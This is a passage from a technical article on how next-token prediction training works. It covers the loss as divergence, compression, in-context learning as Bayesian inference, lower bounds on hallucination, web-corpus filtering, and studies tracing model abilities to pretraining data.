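The divergence is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for any positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q_v/p_v and averaging over p gives Σ p_v ln(q_v/p_v) ≤ Σ q_v − Σ p_v = 0, and the left side is the divergence with its sign reversed. The expected loss is therefore lowest when q equals p. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 percent should expect a higher loss from reporting any others.

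Some other ways of scoring predictions favor exaggeration. If the score were the probability given to the true token, a model that reported the true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would score 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 on average. It would average 0.60 if it put all its probability on " Celsius".

The same split holds for a whole corpus. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, notes that the training loss equals the average divergence over all contexts, plus a constant that does not depend on the model. Nobody knows the constant for web text, so a developer who measures a loss of 2 nats cannot tell how much of it further training could remove.

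To reach zero divergence, a model would have to use every regularity that helps predict the next token, whether in grammar, facts or arithmetic. The shared-minimum argument in the GPT-2 paper relies on the same property.

### Prediction as compression

The loss can also be read as the size of a compressed file. Arithmetic coding can use a model that predicts a text well to store that text in few bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains this connection, which goes back to Shannon's work of 1948.

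Suppose a sender wants to transmit "Water boils at". The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and keeps the part that belongs to "Water". It then divides that part in the same way for the next token, and so on.

| Token | Model's probability | Loss | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
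| " boils" | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/4 to 3/8 | 1/8 |
| " at" | 1/8 | 3 bits | 20/64 to 21/64 | 1/64 |

The order of the vocabulary determines where each part lies (here " is" comes before " boils" and takes the first half of the interval), and the probabilities alone determine its width. The sender transmits the digits 010100 to identify the final interval. The binary fraction 0.010100 equals 20/64, and every binary fraction that starts with these six digits lies between 20/64 and 21/64. The message takes six bits, the sum of the three losses.

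The receiver runs the same model. Since 20/64 lies below 1/2, the first token must be "Water". The receiver gives "Water" to the model, divides the interval from 0 to 1/2 by the new probabilities, and finds " boils" and then " at" in the same way. If the model had given " at" a probability of only 1/64, the message would have taken nine bits. The endpoints rarely line up this neatly, but the code for a whole message is never more than about two bits longer than its total loss.

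Conversely, any compression program can be used to predict the next token. One can append each candidate to the text, compress the result, and treat candidates that add fewer bits to the compressed file as more probable.

Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Their largest model was Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, trained mainly on text. The figures below, from their table of results, give the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

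| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla better figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but Chinchilla compresses better than PNG and FLAC by either set of figures. It had almost certainly seen few images or recordings written out as text, so it must have picked up most of their regularities from the context. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the image and speech files.

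More recent results follow the same pattern. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed news articles published about a year after the release of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, so the models could not have memorised them. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The widely used program zstd reduced this to 2.47, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 0.80, and the one with 14 billion to 0.60.

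All these figures leave out the model itself, which the receiver also needs. Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, so including them makes the compressed version of a gigabyte of Wikipedia about 140 times the size of the original. Greene estimates that the smallest Qwen3 model, with its weights included, would need about 2.9 gigabytes of news before it beat zstd. Sender and receiver can avoid sending weights by starting from the same untrained network and training it in step as the text arrives. The length of the message is then the sum of the losses over all of training, so a model that learns faster compresses better.

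The link with compression is too general to show on its own that language models understand text, though people sometimes cite it as evidence. It applies to gzip as much as to Chinchilla. When Delétang and colleagues used both to continue a passage about the House of Lords, gzip produced jumbled letters, while Chinchilla wrote grammatical sentences about peers. A small compressed file shows that a model has captured a lot of the regularity in a text, but one has to look at particular cases to find out which regularities.

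### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A web document usually stays the same kind of document from one line to the next, so a good predictor has to infer the kind from the opening lines. In-context learning may arise this way.

Suppose that 10% of the list-like documents in a corpus are lists of English words with their French translations, and that 90% are lists of another kind. Each example pair, such as "dog = chien", has probability 0.5 in a translation list and 0.01 in the other kind. By Bayes' rule, each pair multiplies the odds in favour of a translation list by 0.5/0.01, or 50. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after two pairs they are

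(0.1 / 0.9) × 50 × 50 ≈ 278 to 1

Suppose the next line begins "cheese =", that this beginning is equally likely in both kinds of list, and that " fromage" follows with probability 0.9 in a translation list and 0.001 in the other kind. The best prediction for " fromage" is the average of these two numbers, weighted by the probability of each kind of list.

| Pairs seen | Odds for a translation list | Probability of a translation list | Best probability for " fromage" |
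|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 5.6 to 1 | 84.7% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 278 to 1 | 99.6% | 0.90 |

After two pairs, the best next-token prediction is a translation, though no one asked for one and no weight changed.

In the same set-up, an instruction would add little for an ideal predictor. The predictor starts by giving translation lists a weight of one tenth, so the probability it assigns to any such list is at least a tenth of what it would assign if an instruction identified the text as a translation list. Without the instruction, its total loss on the list is therefore at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits higher, however long the list is. Delétang and colleagues give the general form of this inequality for the Solomonoff predictor, an idealised mixture of every predictor that can be written as a computer program.

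Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proved a theorem along these lines. In their model of text, every document has a hidden concept that determines how its tokens follow one another, such as the concept of a short biography. A model that fits the corpus exactly predicts as if it averaged over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

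The difficulty is that prompts are strange documents. A biography goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt made of examples goes from "Albert Einstein was German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and such jumps are improbable in a real biography. Xie and colleagues showed that the right concept wins out as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more evidence for it than the jump could take away:

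Σ_j KL_j(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here θ* is the right concept and θ is any other. The sum adds up, token by token, how far apart their predictions are, and the two terms on the right bound the error from the unnatural start of each example and from the separator between examples. A longer example has more tokens in the sum, so the condition is easier to meet. The theorem also assumes that the corpus includes the concept behind the prompt, and that the text comes from hidden Markov models, which are simpler than real prose. In these models, each token depends on an unseen state that changes step by step.

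To test the theory, the team generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained small networks on it. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with their length. In-context learning disappeared when the training text had only one concept, or when its tokens followed one another at random. It also failed on prompts from new concepts. These results support the idea that the networks were recognising a known kind of document, at least in this artificial setting.

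Another result suggests that a model with a lower loss is not always more capable. A transformer with 16 layers had a loss of 1.33 on held-out text and an in-context accuracy of about 85%. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of about 96%. The theorem covers a model that fits the text exactly, and two models that fit it imperfectly can make different errors.

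Later research is divided on how well the Bayesian account describes real language models. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, covers work in which transformers behaved much like a Bayesian predictor, even on types of function absent from their training. *AutoElicit* (2024), however, describes a study that found violations of the martingale property in large language models. This property requires that a predictor's probabilities not drift in a foreseeable direction as it sees more data of the same kind, and a Bayesian predictor must have it when the order of the data does not matter. The order of examples also made a difference of 10 to 40 percentage points in Xie and colleagues' own experiments. It seems safest to treat the Bayesian calculation as the target that the loss sets, which real models approach to varying degrees.

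### The detective story

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the best-known argument that good prediction requires understanding. He gave it in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit. Sutskever argued that the better a model predicts that name, the better it must understand the story. He described text as "a projection of the world", and said that a network that compresses text well learns some representation of the process that produced it.

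The entropy split supports the argument up to a point. If the clues identify the culprit, a predictor that ignores them has a positive divergence at the token naming the culprit, and following the clues would lower its loss. But the split doesn't show how much of that reduction could come from shallower cues.

Suppose the novel has eight suspects. A predictor that guesses evenly among them has a loss of 3 bits on the name. It could rule out several without following the plot, because the culprit is rarely a character who appears only once, and authors tend to avoid the character everyone suspects early on. If these conventions narrowed the field to two equally likely names, the loss would be 1 bit, and following the clues could reduce the loss only by that remaining bit. For a famous novel, the model might not need even these conventions, because reviews and plot summaries on the web name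 the murderer.

The saving is also tiny when averaged over the whole text. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, saving one bit on the last page lowers the average loss by 0.00001 bits per token. If training does produce an ability to follow plots, the training signal for it must come mostly from the many less dramatic passages where it helps, such as those that require working out who "she" is or which character already knows about the will.

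Shallow cues provably fail in some simple cases. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a trigram model, the standard type in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. The model must complete two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of...". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but in both cases the model sees only "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, any trigram model must get at least half of its completions wrong. To do better, a model has to use information from the start of the sentence.

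The detective argument could be fairly tested in the same way, using pairs of stories that mention every character equally often and in the same places but differ in a single clue that changes the culprit. A model that relied on the habits of the genre would name the same person both times. If Sutskever's argument is right, models with lower loss should do better on such pairs, but the argument cannot show that any particular model can solve them. In the same conversation, he also called reasoning a poorly defined concept and named unreliability as the biggest obstacle to making the models useful.

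### Guarantees for other tasks

In his other example, Sutskever said that a network trained only on text will place red closer to orange than to blue, although it has never seen a photograph. One of Wang's theorems offers a possible explanation.

Accurate predictions tell us which tokens follow a given context. By Bayes' rule, they also tell us which contexts a given token tends to follow. "Red" and "orange" often occur after similar words, so an accurate predictor must represent them with similar distributions of contexts. Wang proves that the distance between two tokens' vectors (their rows in the network's last matrix) then reflects how different their contexts are. On a scale from 0 to 1, the possible error is

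√(ε / f)

where ε is the model's average divergence from the true distribution, in nats, and f is the frequency of the rarer of the two tokens. The proof also needs a condition on the vectors for contexts, which must vary enough to tell different tokens apart.

The error term makes this guarantee weak for most of a real vocabulary. For a token that makes up one in 10,000 of the corpus, the bound is informative only if the divergence ε is below 0.0001 nats, which is probably far closer to perfect than any current model. Token frequencies add up to 1, so at most 10,000 tokens can be that common. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are therefore rarer and need an even smaller ε.

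Wang also derives guarantees for tasks beyond prediction, including one for linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers fit to a model's internal vectors with a small set of labelled examples. Suppose the task is to recognise place names. In "traveled to Jordan", many other place names could replace "Jordan", so a good prediction of the possible words favours the label "place". The theorem bounds how many more mistakes the probe makes than the best possible classifier. The bound gets smaller as the model's divergence falls, as the number of labelled examples grows, and as the vectors of words in the same class cluster more closely. It also depends on how well the label matches the words that would fit. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for tasks that depend on something the likely next words don't reveal.

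Another theorem concerns post-training. If a context allows at most k plausible next tokens, a good base model puts nearly all its probability on them, so reinforcement learning only has to choose among those k. Part of the bound on how far the result can fall short of the best choices then grows with log k instead of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 20 plausible tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, these logarithms are about 3.0 and 10.8. The proof assumes that every plausible token has a probability of at least 1/k, that all others have a probability of exactly zero, and that the scores never rank an implausible token above a plausible one. It also assumes that the contexts the model generates don't differ too much from those in the corpus.

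These results apply mainly to what Wang calls the population level, which ignores the limits of finite data and imperfect training. Wang's accompanying simulation used a vocabulary of 48 tokens in 16 groups of synonyms, with contexts of three tokens. A small transformer trained on 500,000 examples had no information about the groups, yet the distances it learned between them had a correlation of 0.79 with the true differences in context. The simulation illustrates the mechanism well, but its data is much simpler than web text.

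### A floor on false statements

The property that makes honest probabilities optimal also leads base models to make false statements. Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the corpus, and comparable web pages nearly always state a date. The best forecast spreads its probability over all 365 days. This forecast is honest, but a program that samples one date from it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of behaviour when they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

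Their main theorem makes the idea precise. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Then any base model satisfies

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error. The term err_iiv is the error rate when the same model is used to classify statements as valid or not (the "Is it valid?" test). Half the test statements come from the true text and half are errors picked at random, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold of 1/|E|. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the true text that does.

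The proof starts by writing twice the classification error as the fraction of errors above the threshold plus the fraction of true text at or below it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the first fraction can't exceed the model's probability of generating one of those errors. The model's total probability at or below the threshold is at least the second fraction minus δ. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest. Adding the bounds on the two fractions gives the inequality.

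A model with a large δ could get below the floor, but training discourages this. If δ is not zero, one can lower the loss by multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by some constant and rescaling the rest to match. A flexible model that has reached even a local minimum of the loss should therefore have a small δ. This is consistent with OpenAI's published data on GPT-4, whose base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

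For facts without any pattern, the floor takes a more concrete form. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and one way of writing it. Let sr be the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number N of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

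where |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays). They illustrate this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms can matter, though. With δ at zero and a million examples, the guaranteed floor is about 8%, and it takes 100 million to raise it to 18%.

Next-token prediction could still, in principle, produce a model that makes no errors. If the training text were error-free, a model that matched the true distribution perfectly would never state a falsehood, but learning arbitrary facts that well would take an impractical amount of data. A model that always replied "I don't know" would also make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models. Their proof doesn't depend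 on predicting one token at a time, so the same lower bound on errors would apply to any other method of fitting the distribution of text.

The definition of "error" also differs between versions of the theory. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, defined a fact as anything the source of documents could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The 2025 version lets one choose the set of errors, but it still assumes that the training corpus contains none, although web text contains errors.

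### Importance and optimisation

As Brown and colleagues noted, the loss weights every token equally. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to the right dose of a drug and 0.5 to the right adjective in a hotel review, each adds 1 bit to the loss.

Models learn rare facts least well because errors on them add little to the average loss. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imagined corpus that mentions the red shoes of Brand A 1,000 times for every mention of the blue shoes of Brand B. A model that ignored the brand and gave " red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 would have an average loss of only about 0.011 bits on the colour, but it would be wrong about Brand B almost every time. A perfect predictor would tell the brands apart, but a model with limited capacity can lower its total loss more by using that capacity to learn other patterns.

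Liu and colleagues found signs of this in real models. The 4-billion-weight base version of Qwen3 correctly answered 13% of the questions in PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts, but the right answer was among its most probable candidates for 32%. More training on the next-token loss raised accuracy to 30%. Their own method, which also lowers the probability of popular wrong answers, raised it to 38%.

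Gradient descent also does not always reach the lowest possible loss. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits the text exactly, and Wang allows for a small divergence but does not show that training would achieve it. Training sometimes misses even a solution that is simple to state. For example, transformers trained in the usual way fail at a small path-finding puzzle that a perfect next-token predictor would solve. Knowing a model's loss is also not enough to determine how it works inside. Wang notes that multiplying all the context vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusting the token vectors to compensate changes the internal numbers but leaves the predictions exactly the same.

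## What the training text already contains

A perfect predictor would learn every regularity in its corpus, so its abilities would depend on what the corpus contains. The web is full of instructions that people wrote for each other, often followed by a good response. To find out how much of a model's ability comes from such pages, researchers have counted them, removed them from the corpus, and estimated their effect on the weights.

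### From crawl to corpus

Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, crawl the web themselves, but many developers start from Common Crawl, which has saved snapshots of the web since 2007. Leading developers rarely publish how they process the crawled text, so the best descriptions come from open projects. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) document in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they turned 96 snapshots into FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

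The team first had to separate each page's text from its code, menus and advertisements. Common Crawl offers a text-only version, but it keeps a lot of menu text, and models trained on it did worse than models trained on text the team extracted itself. The team then removed pages from blocklisted adult sites, pages that a classifier did not recognise as English, and pages with a lot of internal repetition, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

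To remove duplicates, the FineWeb team looked for documents that were at least 75% alike, judging by their overlapping five-word sequences, and kept one from each group. Doing this across all the snapshots at once left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them hardly improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that survived was worse for training than the text removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Pages that appear in many snapshots are often decent. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models, and further filters reduced this to 15 trillion. FineWeb has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

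Ettinger and colleagues built the web portion of Olmo 3's corpus from 104 snapshots, the last from the end of 2024, and counted the documents at each step.

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| Filters for spam, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of passages repeated across documents | 9.7 billion |

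Fewer than 4% of the documents remained. General web pages supplied about 76% of the tokens in the final pretraining mix, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.9%. The raw data for newer projects contains just as much duplication. *CuraWeb* (2026), another English web corpus, started with 184.9 billion documents from 2013 to 2024, of which only 41.4 billion were distinct.

### What the filters favour

Each of these steps involves a judgement about what is worth learning. To make theirs, Penedo and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1.71 billion weights on different versions of the corpus and compared their scores on eight benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of common sense and school knowledge. Of 16 candidate filters, they kept the three that raised the average score most. One removes any document in which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. Benchmark scores therefore helped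 determine which pages stayed in the corpus, even though nobody labelled tasks in the text.

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value. The FineWeb team used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an existing assistant, to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, with a prompt that emphasised grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They trained a small classifier to imitate these ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which came to 1.3 trillion tokens. Training on this subset raised accuracy on ARC, a test of school science, from 46% to 57%. The filtering also changed the mix of subjects, with a larger share of pages on education and history and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel.

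Ettinger and colleagues also trained a classifier to score text quality. Its examples of good text came from four datasets: answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, a collection of instructions with responses, and two sets of chatbot conversations. Its examples of bad text were a sample of ordinary web pages. They then repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times and dropped the lowest-scoring ones. Although they deliberately kept chat data out of this stage of training, they selected web pages partly for their resemblance to chat data.

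Models may not need this filtering to become capable. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that models with at least 330 million weights, if trained for long enough, reached a lower loss when trained on unfiltered Common Crawl text than on any of five filtered versions. These experiments used at most 10 billion tokens of text, repeated many times, so discarding any of it was a serious disadvantage. When trillions of tokens are available, filtering may still be worthwhile because it saves computing power.

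### Demonstrations without labels

Many of the pages that remain after filtering consist of a task followed by a response. A forum thread opens with a question and continues with answers. A worksheet contains a problem, then the word "Solution" and the worked steps. In a manual, a heading names a goal and numbered steps explain how to reach it.

One page of exam questions in Cohere's training data contains a question about the slope of a straight line through two points, four formulas labelled A to D, and then the correct answer, C. When a model predicts that final letter, the question and all four formulas are in its context. A model that can't recognise the right formula can do no better than guess from how often each letter is correct, while one that can will have a lower loss. The loss on that letter is the same as in instruction tuning, where the question would be the prompt and the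 letter the response. The page therefore works as a demonstration, even though nobody labelled it as one.

An instruction in web text differs from an instruction tuning example in who is addressing whom. The author of a worksheet that begins "Solve for x" was writing for students. The trainers didn't add the phrase, and nothing marks it as something the network should carry out. The model learns when such phrases occur and what follows them, which is often another exercise, as in GPT-3's response to the frog prompt. The text used in classic pretraining therefore contains instructions, even though the trainers give the model no explicit instructions of their own.

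A corpus of trillions of tokens contains examples of almost any common task, so finding a demonstration in it doesn't prove that the model learned from that demonstration. A given page may have had hardly any effect on the weights, and the model might have acquired the same skill from other pages. Showing that a model learned a skill from particular pages requires either training without them or estimating the result of doing so.

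### Accidental translations

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, counted translation examples in training text and also removed them. They studied PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. Its developers had not deliberately included translation examples in its 780 billion training tokens, half of which came from social media conversations.

The researchers split the corpus into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, each a document or part of one. A program tagged the language of each token to find pieces that mixed English with any of 44 other languages. Another program turned each sentence into a vector and matched sentences in the two languages whose vectors were close together. About 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence, for a total of more than 30 million translation pairs. The team read 100 of the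 English–French pieces and found translations in 20 and related content, such as a summary in the other language, in another 20. Most of the rest contained unrelated text on the same page, foreign names and references, or people switching between languages.

The pairs were good enough to learn from. A conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard dataset.

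To test whether PaLM-like models use this material, the team trained smaller versions on about 105 billion tokens each, replacing the examples that contained translations with other text. The table shows average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian.

| Weights | Examples in the prompt | All text | Translations removed | All detected bilingual text removed |
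|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| 8 billion | 0 | 24.0 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| 8 billion | 5 | 30.4 | 27.4 | 25.9 |

Translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples, but when the team removed them, the smaller model's translation score without examples in the prompt fell by more than half. The larger model lost only 2 to 3 points. When the team also removed the text in other languages, the larger model still scored 17.3 without examples, but its remaining ability was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet.

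This is good evidence that small models learn to translate partly from accidental translations. What the larger model relied on instead is less clear. The language tagger made mistakes, so some foreign text remained. The matching program compared whole sentences, so it would have missed a remark about a single foreign word, like the one about "parfum" in GPT-2's training text. The larger model may have been better at learning from this remaining text, or at connecting languages through similar words. Briakou and colleagues tested only two sizes, and nobody has retrained the full PaLM without its translations.

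The team also looked at the labels that came just before translated sentences. The English name of a language followed by a colon, such as "French:", occurred 1,464 times, and researchers were already using this format to prompt models for translations. A language's own name for itself, such as "Français:", occurred 981 times. Prompting the full PaLM with these native names raised its average score for translation out of English from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a measure of overlap in character sequences. Most of the gain came from PaLM producing the right language more often, 97% of the time instead of 69%. Codes such as "FR:" improved the score only for the four languages in the table. For the 29 languages with the least text, the team found no such codes in the corpus, and using them lowered the score from 28.3 to 2.7. With five examples in the prompt, switching from English names to native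 ones made no difference.

### Parallel phrases and in-context learning

Ordinary prose rarely has the fixed format of a few-shot prompt. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suggest that models learn to use such prompts from pairs of phrases that repeat a pattern more loosely, which they call parallel structures. In a medical abstract, for example, "mortality rates again in 2015" comes shortly before "Infant mortality in 2013". The first phrase helps a model predict that a year will follow the second "in".

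To find these pairs automatically, they treated each phrase as a small training example, with a context c and a final token x. They took a pretrained GPT-2, trained it for one step on the earlier phrase, and measured how much this helped with the later one:

α = log p(x_later | c_later; new weights) − log p(x_later | c_later; old weights)

If α is large, the two phrases probably follow the same pattern. To save computing power, the researchers ran the training step on 128 earlier phrases at a time. The pairs they found included repeated wording, dates in the same format, and basketball players followed by their positions. The phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average.

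The team then replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, and continued training four GPT-2 models, from 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the altered text. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the last word of a list, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. Accuracy above chance fell by an average of 51% across the four models. Replacing the same number of tokens at random places lowered it by only 1.5%. When the team instead fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task, those trained on text with altered pairs were nearly as accurate as those trained on text with random replacements. The models trained on altered pairs could therefore still learn the tasks, but were worse at learning them from a prompt.

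Exact repetition explains only part of the effect. Damaging the other parallel structures while leaving repeated phrases intact still lowered accuracy by 38%. Damaging tokens with other kinds of dependence on distant text lowered it by 17.5%.

Chen and colleagues could not afford to train from scratch, so their models could already learn in context when the experiment began. They chose random tokens because these would make the models unlearn the pattern. A model trained on such text is penalised for expecting a pattern to continue where it normally would. The experiment shows that in-context learning depends on parallel structures continuing to be useful, but it is weaker evidence that those structures produced the ability. The drop was smaller in larger models, about 38% for the largest and 71% for the smallest.

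### Procedures behind arithmetic answers

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect of individual documents on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Retraining such models once for each missing document would be impossible, so they used influence functions, a statistical method for approximating the result:

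influence of a document = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the document. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss, and multiplying by −H⁻¹ converts the gradient into an estimate of how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly more in training. The last factor, ∇f, measures how much that shift would change the log-probability of the model's answer. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

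For each model, the team computed this score for 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens sampled from the pretraining data) and 80 questions. Half the questions were about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half were simple mathematics problems, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points, and the models showed their working.

For factual questions, the answer itself appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the team found the answer there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Lower-ranked documents in the sample contained steps of the answer for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so this was not simply because the answers were missing from the sample.

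The influential documents for mathematics questions tended to show the calculation worked with other numbers. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included one with a formula or code for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, supplied about ten times as many of the top documents as its share of the corpus would predict.

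These results fit the idea that worked examples teach a general procedure. However, the sample was a small fraction of the corpus, and the models may have relied on rarer documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but describe their results as "evidence, and not proof". The method also estimates influence only through the feed-forward parts of the network and treats attention as fixed. The answers came from instruction-tuned versions of the models, and the study leaves out the influence of the instruction-tuning data.

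### Chatbot text and instruction data

The three studies mostly concern text from before chatbots became popular. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted many of its responses online, sometimes with the requests that prompted them. Crawled training text can now include instructions that people gave to another AI system, followed by the kind of reply that developers want. It is unclear how much of the web is such text. Such text can't explain the early results, because GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM were trained before ChatGPT existed, but it is another possible reason for assistant-like behaviour in newer base models.

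Developers also add such text on purpose. Ettinger and colleagues kept material in the form of tasks out of the main pretraining stage, partly because there was too little of it to matter among trillions of tokens. They also left it out because its disproportionate effect on test scores would have made it hard to compare other sources. They added it in the next stage, midtraining, which still uses next-token prediction. The 100 billion tokens of this stage were divided as follows:

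| Type of text | Share of midtraining tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.5% |
| Code, about half of it rewritten by models | 20.0% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning, mostly generated by models | 8.3% |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0% |

Some of this text closely resembles the tests that developers use to judge base models. For one dataset, a model rewrote Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions. For another, the team generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a standard benchmark. The instructions came from the Flan and Tülu 3 collections. In the Tülu data, the developers separated requests from replies with blank lines instead of the usual special markers, so requests are formatted like ordinary paragraphs.

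The instructions made up only about 0.1% of all the tokens in the two stages, but they count as explicit because the trainers supplied them. It is therefore no longer accurate to say that a base model such as Olmo 3 has never received explicit instructions.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training one model on the same 100-billion-token mix and two more on variants that changed some of the science and reasoning data, then averaging the weights of all three. Some developers also include synthetic text in the main stage of training. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports using 20.7 trillion pretraining tokens from web pages up to October 2025, code, PDFs and "large-scale synthetic data". The tracing studies would be harder to interpret for these models, since a skill might come from accidental demonstrations, deliberate ones, or both.

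### Models trained on old text

One way around this problem is to train on text from before computers. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" of the same design on FineWeb, using the same amount of computing.

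Talkie did about as well as its twin on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 halved the overall gap. The team suspects that errors in the scanned text and a different range of subjects account for much of the rest.

One test used Python, a programming language from the 1990s. The team put several example functions in the context, asked the model to write a new one, and gave it 100 attempts at each problem. Models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than those trained on the web, though the larger ones did better. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the context included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a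 minus sign. The result is modest, but it's hard to attribute to memorised code.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, repeated about two and a half times. They tested several base models on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers. Guessing would score about 25%.

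| Base model | Text up to | Weights | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
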